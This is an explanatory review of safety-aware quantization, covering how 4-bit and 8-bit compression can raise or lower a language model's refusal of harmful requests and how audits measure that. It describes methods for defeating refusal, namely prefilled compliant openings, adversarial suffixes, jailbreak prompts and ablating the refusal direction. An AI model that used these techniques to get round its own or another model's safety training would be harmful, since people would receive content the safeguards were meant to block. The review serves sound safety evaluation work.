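# Safety-aware quantization: can compression be made to preserve a language model's refusals?

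## How quantization works and how refusal is measured

Quantization compresses a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Developers usually release a language model with 16 bits per weight. A quantized copy uses 8, 4 or sometimes 3, so it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) note in *AWQ* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take 350 GB at 16 bits, more than the 192 GB on one B200 GPU. At 4 bits, the same weights would take roughly 88 GB. Most chat models on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies. Kaya (2026) observes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and that people usually check only its capability afterwards.

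The usual quantization methods minimise numerical error and contain no term for refusal, which quantization can change. Safety-aware quantization also aims for the compressed model to still refuse the harmful requests that the original refused. Any test of a safety-aware method compares the full-precision original (the 16-bit model) with a build, meaning a quantized copy with a particular method, format and bit width.

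### Rounding to a grid

A quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. It has three parameters: the bit width b, the scale s, which is the distance between neighbouring grid values, and the zero-point z, which is the integer code for the value zero. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard form in two steps:

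code = clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

Q(w) = s · (code − z)

The clamp replaces any code outside the permitted range with the nearest code inside it. With 4 bits there are 16 codes, from 0 to 15. If the scale is 0.1 and the zero-point is 8, the grid runs from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 divided by 0.1 gives 2.34, which rounds to 2. Adding the zero-point gives the stored code, 10, and the model computes with 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2. The rounding error, quantized weight minus original weight, is −0.034.

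The rounding error is at most half a step, here 0.05, for weights within the grid's range, but it has no such limit for weights outside it. A weight of 1.15, for example, is clipped to 0.7. Doubling the scale to 0.2 extends the range to −1.6 through 1.4, so that weight becomes 1.2, but a weight of 0.28, which was rounded to 0.3 on the finer grid, now becomes 0.2. A larger scale therefore reduces clipping of the few large weights but rounds all the others more coarsely.

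If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single very large weight would stretch the grid for all the others, so most 4-bit formats give each small group of weights its own scale. The scales also take up space, so Kaya's 4-bit builds use 4.5 bits per weight with a group size of 64 and 5.0 with a group size of 32.

### Weights, activations, and when the rounding happens

A model's activations are the intermediate values it computes from an input. Weight-only quantization leaves them at 16 bits. The usual notation for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations is W4A16. The hardware converts the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying, which saves memory traffic but no arithmetic, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *QDA*. Weight-only quantization still speeds up generation, because a model generating one token at a time spends most of its time loading weights. Formats such as W8A8 and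 W4A4 also quantize the activations, so that the multiplication can run on faster low-precision circuits.

Quantizing both weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4) is much harder than quantizing the weights alone. The weights are fixed and can be analyzed in advance, but the activations change with every input, and a few channels have far larger values than the rest. The quantization range has to cover these outliers, which leaves only a few levels for the ordinary values.

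Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a finished model without retraining its weights. It needs only a calibration set, a small sample of text run through the model to measure its activations. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) continues training the model while simulating the rounding. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of each weight and uses the rounded version only to compute the model's output. Without the master copy, rounding would erase small updates. Suppose training increases the weight of 0.234 by 0.001 at a time on the grid above. The rounded weight stays at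 0.2 while the master copy accumulates these increases, then changes to 0.3 once the master copy passes 0.25.

Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get no signal through it. The common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if rounding left the value unchanged and passes no gradient for values that the clamp has cut off. This approximation is crude, but it lets the weights adapt to the grid. QAT often recovers accuracy that PTQ loses at very low bit widths, though it takes much more computation.

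### How PTQ methods reduce the error

Most PTQ methods work through the model one linear layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and X the inputs that reach it when the calibration set runs through the model. The layer's correct output is WX, and the method looks for a quantized version that minimises

||WX − Q(W)Q(X)||²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two outputs, or the reconstruction error of the layer. In weight-only formats Q(X) is simply X.

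Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, rounds each weight to the closest grid value. This minimizes each weight's error but ignores how the errors add up. For example, if two weights, 0.234 and 0.134, always receive equal inputs, their combined effect on the output depends on their sum. Round-to-nearest stores them as 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3 instead of 0.368.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) adjusts later weights to compensate for rounding errors in earlier ones. It rounds the first weight to 0.2, adds the missing 0.034 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.168 to 0.2. The total is now 0.4, and the output error has fallen from 0.068 to 0.032, although the second weight is further from its original value than when each weight was rounded separately. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ uses the matrix XXᵀ, computed from the calibration set, to calculate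 how much of each error to pass on. It works through the weight matrix column by column, and Frantar and colleagues report quantizing a model of 175 billion weights in about four GPU-hours.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) reduces rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest activations. Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to 3 bits, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37. Mixed precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by multiplying an important weight by some factor before rounding and dividing the matching input by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.234 becomes 0.468, rounds to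 0.5, and acts on the halved input like a weight of 0.25. The error is 0.016, compared with −0.034 without scaling. On average, scaling divides the error by the factor, as long as the larger weights do not widen the spacing of the grid they share with neighbouring weights. AWQ searches for the scaling that gives the smallest layer error, and on OPT-6.7B it also reached a perplexity of 11.39, with every weight at 3 bits.

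Such scaling is one case of an equivalent transformation. For any invertible matrix T,

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

so a method can reshape weights and activations before rounding without altering what the unrounded layer computes. A diagonal T rescales channels. A rotation mixes them, which spreads an outlier over many channels until none stands out. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations by optimization instead of fixing them beforehand, and can hand the transformed weights to GPTQ for the final rounding. At W4A4 this matters a great deal. In Wee and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, whose original has a perplexity of 7.23, round-to-nearest gave 118.39 and GPTQ alone 60.80, while SpinQuant gave 8.57.

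Layer error is an imperfect guide even to accuracy, because it leaves out errors that build up from layer to layer. Li and colleagues tested how often different measures ranked pairs of quantized checkpoints in the same order as accuracy did. Across 44 pairs, layer error matched the accuracy ranking 73% of the time. KL divergence, which measures how far the quantized model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, matched it 82% of the time. Refusal can enter the layer objective only through X, meaning through the choice of calibration text, which affects the result.

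### Where refusal comes from

A language model is first trained to continue text, and at that stage it does not reliably decline requests. Refusal comes mostly from later training. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with suitable replies, some of which are refusals. In preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains it towards replies that raters prefer. Internal evidence from one model fits this account. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-3, an open model, and looks in both for the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. The base model's signal has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the tuned model's refusal signal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

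This later training mainly affects the opening of a reply. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a reply that
 starts with "I cannot" is by far most likely to continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Sure, here is" as an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the training's effect is therefore concentrated in the first few tokens, where it makes openings like "I cannot" more likely. This leaves models vulnerable to prefilling, where someone else writes the start of the reply. If that start is compliant, many models continue with it.

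This shallowness depends on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe replies at each token. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard procedure. Most released models have not had such training, and in those models a small change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

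Researchers can also locate refusal in a model's activations. The refusal direction r is the mean activation over harmful requests minus the mean over harmless ones, at a chosen layer and token position. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute it from 128 requests of each kind and use 32 more of each to pick the layer and position that work best. Two interventions test whether r controls behaviour. Ablation replaces every activation x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx, where r̂ is the unit vector along r, which removes the component of x in that direction. Addition replaces x with x + r. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) established that r controls refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Ablation largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the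 chat models had previously refused, and addition made the models refuse harmless ones.

Later work complicates the claim that there is exactly one such direction. In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating the direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The single direction is still useful for studying refusal, but finding it unchanged after quantization would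 not prove that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

### Turning replies into rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies; lower is safer. The refusal rate is the share that it refuses. The two don't always add up to 100%, because heavily compressed models sometimes produce replies that neither comply nor refuse. ASR also depends on the prompts and test conditions. For the same uncompressed Llama-2-7B, Chhabra and Khalili measured an ASR of 16% on plain harmful requests and 9% with adversarial suffixes (strings of text that an attacker appends to break the refusal). When the attacker manipulated how the model samples its tokens, the ASR ranged from under 1% to 27%, depending on whether the prompt used the model's normal chat format.

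A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so a fair evaluation also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Test sets for this use safe requests that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and the WildJailbreak evaluation set includes 210 benign requests in the style of a jailbreak. Even before compression, the three models in Kaya's study, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, fully or partly refused 17% to 26% of the safe XSTest prompts.

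The simplest way to label replies is keyword matching, which searches each reply for phrases such as "I am sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Chhabra and Khalili score their models this way. The method is unreliable in two situations that matter for quantization. If the experimenter has prefilled the start of the reply, the forced text takes the place where these phrases normally appear. If a badly damaged quantized model produces gibberish, the reply contains none of the phrases and counts as a successful attack.

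A judge model avoids both problems by reading the request together with the reply. Kaya used Qwen2.5-14B to sort replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and counted the first two as harmful. Judges also make errors. On replies with a prefilled start, the judge agreed with human labels 78%, 81% and 90% of the time for the three models, but kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.50, 0.60 and 0.52. The judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labelling. Much of the gap came from replies that hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which the judge tended to count as harmless and the human labeller counted as harmful. Human labels are usually the reference standard, but they are slow to produce, and Kaya alone produced all of them here, without knowing which build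 had written each reply.

### Shift, churn and the paired test

Suppose an original and its 4-bit build both answer the same 500 harmful prompts. The original complies with 100. On 40 prompts the build complies where the original refused, and on 38 it refuses where the original complied:

| | Build complies | Build refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 62 | 38 |
| Original refuses | 40 | 360 |

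Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction, here 78 of 500, or 15.6%. The shift is the net change in the compliance rate, which rises by 0.4 points, from 20.0% (100 prompts) to 20.4% (102 prompts). Looking only at the 40 new failures would suggest that quantization had damaged the model's safety, while looking only at the ASR would miss the churn.

High churn without a shift is common, even at 8 bits. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two unmodified models and got identical text every time, so the software added no noise. The 8-bit builds of the three models made almost the same predictions on reference text as the originals, but changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The corresponding shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. When the start of the reply is prefilled, many replies are close to the boundary between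 complying and refusing, so a tiny early change can determine whether the rest of the text complies or refuses. An 8-bit build is therefore a good baseline for judging a 4-bit one.

McNemar's test is the standard way to tell whether a shift is more than chance when both models answer the same prompts. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and checks whether the changed labels split as fair coin tosses would. A split of 40 to 38 gives a p-value of about 0.91, which is no sign of a shift. If the same 78 changes had split 50 to 28, the shift would be 4.4 points and the p-value about 0.02. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the same difference, 20.0% against 24.4%, and the shift might be missed. Pairing removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder to refuse than others.

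A small test can miss a real change, so a high p-value does not establish that a build is safe. To claim that nothing important has changed, a study needs an interval that excludes any change large enough to matter. Kaya calls a build equivalent to its original only if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero.

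## What ordinary quantization does to refusal

Models quantized to 8 bits per weight usually refuse about as often as their originals. At 4 bits, some refuse far less, many hardly change, and a few refuse more. Neither bit width alone nor the usual quality checks distinguish these cases.

### Audits across methods and models

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four PTQ methods on two chat models. AWQ and QUIK round individual weights, though QUIK leaves the most sensitive ones unquantized. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, in which one code stands for several weights. The researchers asked each build 1,067 sensitive questions, and a judge model that agreed with human experts 92% of the time labelled the replies. The table gives the share of replies the judge labelled safe, which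 includes both refusals and harmless answers.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. On both models, the 2-bit AQLM build was safer than at least one 4-bit build. Human labels confirmed that QUIK left Llama almost unchanged, with 90.8% of replies safe compared with 90.6% for the original. By the same labels, 78.8% of the 2-bit QuIP# build's replies were safe, though 6.3% were gibberish or repetition and so neither safe nor unsafe. A larger version of the audit covers 66 quantized variants, and Kaya reports that it also finds no method consistently safest.

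In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a build's general quality holds up. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. Most are in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Eleven are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. The most common 4-bit GGUF format, Q4_K_M, changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.73 points. The change reached 8.18 points in 3-bit GGUF builds, 16.36 in 2-bit GGUF builds, 51.36 in GPTQ builds, and 56.82 in AWQ builds.

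Most of the large falls in refusal did not show up in quality scores. Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality drops by no more than 2 points while its refusal falls by at least 10. Nine builds qualify, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The worst, a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, lost 68.18 points on the study's direct measure of refusal, while its BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, rose by 8.49 points. Rounding alone would not normally improve quality that much, so some other difference between the builds, such as the software or the prompt format, may account for part of the fall. A faulty judge is a less likely explanation, because when Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies, it agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them and every hidden-danger verdict stayed the same.

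Not every audit finds such losses. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied quantization together with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. According to Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, they found that standard 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for most models and that temperature had larger effects.

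All the models in Kharinaev's and Kadadekar's audits have 8 billion weights or fewer. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They quantized the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. At low bit widths, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose only 3%. The bit width at which refusal collapsed differed by up to four bits between model families. These figures don't carry over directly to quantized weights, but they again show that quality checks such as perplexity can miss a loss of refusals.

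### How the detector affects the result

A change in measured refusal can also come from the detector. Abbas and colleagues work this out with a simple model. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If s and c are the same for the original and the build, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by s + c − 1. A detector that does better than chance can then understate the effect of quantization, but it can't show an effect where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one. If s or c differs between the two, both errors are possible. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests before and after quantization, and the detector never flags anything else as a refusal. If the detector catches 80% of the original's refusals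 but only 70% of the build's, because the build words them differently, the measured rate falls from 48% to 42% although the true rate is unchanged.

Keyword detectors are prone to missing refusals. Abbas and colleagues began with a common design that searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases. It missed the refusals of one model family because that family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the list had a straight one. It also missed refusals that came after a long preamble. Two annotators labelled a sample of replies that deliberately included these cases. The original detector caught 33% of the refusals in that sample, and a version that normalised the apostrophes and searched the whole reply caught 80%.

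The study covers eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, each at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. Abbas and colleagues tested each version on the 520 plain harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard test set. At 4 bits, the corrected detector recorded an average fall in refusal of 4.7 points across the models. Calibration against the human labels reduced the fall to 3.6 points, because the detector had missed refusals amounting to 1.1 points. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points, and replies that neither refused nor did harm made up the remaining 1.0 point or so.

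This calibration assumes that replies with the same automated labels are equally likely to be harmful at 16 bits and at 4 bits. The estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear if such replies were 2.6 points less likely to be harmful at 4 bits, and the human sample is too small to rule that out. The annotators also often disagreed before settling on final labels (kappa 0.38). Still, for all eight models, refusal changed in the same direction when measured with WildGuard, a separate classifier, as with the corrected detector.

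The effect varied widely across the models in this average. Under the corrected detector, four models failed to refuse a significantly larger share of harmful requests after 4-bit quantization, with an increase of 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B. In the other four models, the share changed by 1.2 points or less.

Quantizing to 4 bits increased over-refusal in some models and reduced it in others. The average refusal rate on the safe XSTest prompts barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 points in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 points in SmolLM2-360M. The two Qwen models changed in opposite directions even though they belong to the same family and went through the same quantizer.

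The 8-bit results also need care, because the refusal label on a single request depended partly on the other requests in its batch. Abbas and colleagues used LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, and found that SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by about 10 points. When they ran the same 520 requests in a different order, which changed the batches, only 4% of the 8-bit replies stayed identical, compared with 92% at 16 bits. The refusal label changed on 35 requests at 8 bits and on one at 16 bits. The overall rise was similar in both orders, at 9.2 and 10.0 points. Further tests on multiple-choice questions showed that the dependence on the batch came from rounding the activations. NF4, which leaves activations at 16 bits, showed almost none of it.

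### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's study of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B looks most closely at individual builds. The 8-bit builds again serve as the baseline, and they did not change any rate significantly.

Kaya tested the models in two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote its own opening. Kaya had noticed the free-start effect on a separate set of 200 prompts and used these 400 to check whether it held. The table shows the 4-bit build's compliance rate minus the original's, in points, based on the judge's labels.

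| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. When given a compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The label changed towards harm on 68 requests and away from it on 33. Human labels showed a larger rise of 19.4 points, but with a wide interval, from 6.0 to 33.4. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with 54 labels changing towards refusal and 13 towards compliance. In the 8-bit build of the same model, compliance changed by −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

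Alongside the fall, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Its refusal rate on the plain safe prompts of XSTest hardly changed. The build therefore seems to refuse more jailbreak-style prompts whether or not they are harmful, rather than being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance or correct it for multiple tests.

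Llama-3.2-3B's shift also depended on how the reply opened. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening for the same jailbreak prompts, the shift shrank to −1.3 points. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +6.8 points with only two tokens supplied and smaller with none, a rise from 1.6% to 4.3%.

General damage to the model does not explain either result. Kaya measured this damage as the drop in the likelihood each build assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop of the three models at 4 bits but the largest shift. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, caused the largest drop of any format but changed Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate by only −0.7 points.

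### Separating the pattern of the error from its size

Two explanations remained. Refusal might be so sensitive that any error as large as 4-bit rounding would shift it in the same direction in a given model. Or the direction might depend on exactly which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered. To tell which was right, Kaya built versions of each model with errors as large as the real ones but arranged differently, and other versions with the real error scaled down or up.

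The weight of 0.234 from the earlier example, with its rounding error of −0.034, shows how this works.

- The mirror image subtracts the error instead of adding it. The weight becomes 0.268.
- The shuffled version keeps all the errors but hands them to different weights in the same group of 64. If a neighbouring weight of 0.28 had rounded to 0.3, the weight of 0.234 might receive that error of +0.02 and become 0.254.
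- The Gaussian version replaces the errors with random noise, scaled so that each row of the weight matrix moves by the same overall amount as under rounding.
- The half and double doses multiply the real error by 0.5 and by 2. The weight becomes 0.217 or 0.166.

All these versions run at 16 bits. As a check, Kaya also added the real error, unaltered, to the 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts, which rules out the low-precision software as their cause. The table gives each result as the change in compliance from the original, in points.

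| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half dose | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double dose | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average is distinguishable from zero. Reversing the real error reverses the sign of the estimated shift, and scaling the error scales the shift almost in proportion. So the specific pattern of rounding determines the direction of the shift, and the size of the error determines how large the shift is.

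The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Neither mirror image differs significantly from the original on its own, although each clearly differs from the real build. In Llama-3.2-3B the shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift does not change sign with the error. Single random draws also moved Llama-3.2-3B by as much as 7 points, so random errors of this size can change refusal too and cancel out only on average. Six draws give a rough estimate of that average.

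The half-dose result matters most to anyone who checks builds with perplexity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the half dose changed likelihood by 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). That change would probably not show up in a perplexity check, but compliance with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

Other quantizers leave different errors in the same weights. AWQ reproduced the forced-start shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the free-start shift in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0 points). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Q4_K_M's larger size does not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because another 4-bit build with the same 5.0 bits per weight shifted that model by 4.1 points. GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.2 points.

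MXFP4 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16.0 points, more than the default 4-bit build did, although the two rounding errors are almost unrelated, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07. This result fits less well than the others. Llama-3.2-3B may tend to refuse more under several kinds of rounding, and six random draws would not necessarily reveal that tendency.

The study covers three small models from two developers. All the main results use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, with replies capped at 128 tokens. One person produced all the human labels, which cover only the forced start. Kaya ran the full set of matched versions only in the two cases that had shown a shift. For Qwen3-4B's forced start, which had shown none, the mirror image, two shuffled versions and one Gaussian version all stayed within 1.1 points of the original. The experiment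 therefore explains those two shifts but does not show how often 4-bit builds of other models shift.

### The refusal direction survives

Quantization does very little damage to the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili computed the direction separately in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and compared it with the direction in the original models. After LLM.int8() and AWQ, the cosine similarity was between 0.99 and 0.996, and the direction worked best at the same layer and token position as before. After pruning, which compresses a model by setting many weights to zero, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90.

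Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay as safe as the original because they keep its refusal mechanism. Their tests don't establish this, because they measured attack success only in models whose refusal direction had changed, and all of those were pruned. Kadadekar's results count against the conclusion. In every AWQ and GPTQ build he examined, the refusal direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. This included builds whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 50 points, so the similarity did not distinguish dangerous builds from the others.

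Quantization can change a model's behaviour while leaving its refusal direction intact. If it shifted every activation by the same amount along that direction, the averages for harmful and harmless requests would shift equally, so the difference between them, which defines the direction, would stay the same. But every request would then lie closer to, or further from, the point at which the model refuses.

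Kaya measured this kind of movement by projecting each build's activations onto the original model's refusal direction, just before the reply begins (or continues, in the forced start). A lower projection should mean less refusal, and the two main shifts fit that expectation. The projection was 0.80 lower than the original's in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.13 higher in the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B. In both models, the mirror image moved the projection the opposite way.

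Across all the builds, however, the projection predicted behaviour poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian version lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. The same model's 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 in the free start, where compliance did not change. The double-dose version of Llama-3.2-3B refused more than any other version but had a lower projection than the original. The correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 over 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 over 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047).

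Other internal measures have not done much better. Kadadekar found that neurons which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorb 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this held for safe and dangerous builds alike. For the key-value cache, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that the collapse depends on whether the channels that carry refusal also have outlying activations. Nobody has yet shown that this overlap predicts which builds with quantized weights will lose refusals.

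In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a model recognizes danger separately from whether it refuses. Before the model writes its first token, they decode its internal state at each layer into the highest-ranked words and count those related to risk and refusal. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more such words than a harmless one with alarming vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means that the counts do not separate the two. They computed the score for six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and compared it with how harmful the replies were, because a model can retain the danger signal after quantization and still comply.

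### Which decisions flip

The original model's margin on a decision is a better guide than the refusal direction to whether quantization will reverse it. The margin is the gap between the model's scores for the two options, such as a first token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. A small disturbance can reverse a decision only if the margin is small.

Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, measured these margins on the first token of the reply. As Kaya reports, they found that the refusals that break under 4-bit quantization are the ones that had the smallest margins in the original model. They also found that modeling rounding error as random noise in the weights predicts too few flips. Like the matched perturbations, this suggests that rounding error does not act like random noise, though they measured a single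 token instead of a whole reply.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, they found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise to them, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, which gives a way to estimate how many decisions will flip from the original model's margins.

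Outside refusal, there is strong evidence that quantization mostly flips decisions with small margins, though there are exceptions. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines quantized reward models, which score replies used to train other models. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical quantization noise. Language models acting as judges were less predictable. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge changed 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because many decisions with large margins also flipped.

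Some flips would occur without quantization. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how many decisions change in two models when only the software, the batch or the server session changes. The 4-bit builds flipped at least about 5 points more decisions than any of these changes did. The 8-bit builds flipped only 0.9 to 1.9 points more than a restart did, so the effect of 8-bit quantization is much easier to confuse with this noise.

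Margins predict churn (how many labels change) better than they predict shift (the net change in refusal rate). If a model has many weak refusals and equally many weak acceptances, quantization could reverse similar numbers of each and leave the refusal rate unchanged. Q4_K_M did roughly this in Kaya's study, changing 15.8% of the labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B without a significant shift in either.

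### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar's audit and Kaya's study both tested Llama-3.2-3B, and their results conflict for some formats. Refusal fell by 22.73 points in Kadadekar's AWQ build and 20.91 points in the GPTQ build. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant shift on jailbreaks, and the GPTQ build refused more. The rounded weights that AWQ or GPTQ produces depend on the calibration text, group size and software. If the exact rounding error determines whether refusal rises or falls, two builds made with the same method can move in opposite directions. A conversion can also fail, and Kaya excluded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because its likelihood had collapsed.

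The two studies also used different prompts. Kadadekar measured refusal on plain harmful requests and Kaya on jailbreaks, so the gap between their figures may not come from the builds alone. The choice of prompts affects how much a model's refusal rate can change. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench requests at 16 bits, so its rate could hardly rise, and few of its refusals were close enough to the boundary between refusing and complying to flip. Jailbreaks and supplied openings bring many more replies near that boundary. An audit that uses only plain requests can miss a shift like Qwen2.5-3B's, which is largest once a reply has begun to comply.

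The choice of judge changes the size of a measured effect more often than its direction. Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift was +6.2 points under Kaya's main judge, +11.0 under Llama Guard and +19.4 under the human labels. These figures differ partly because Llama Guard labels a reply safe or unsafe, while the main judge checks whether it does what the request asked for.

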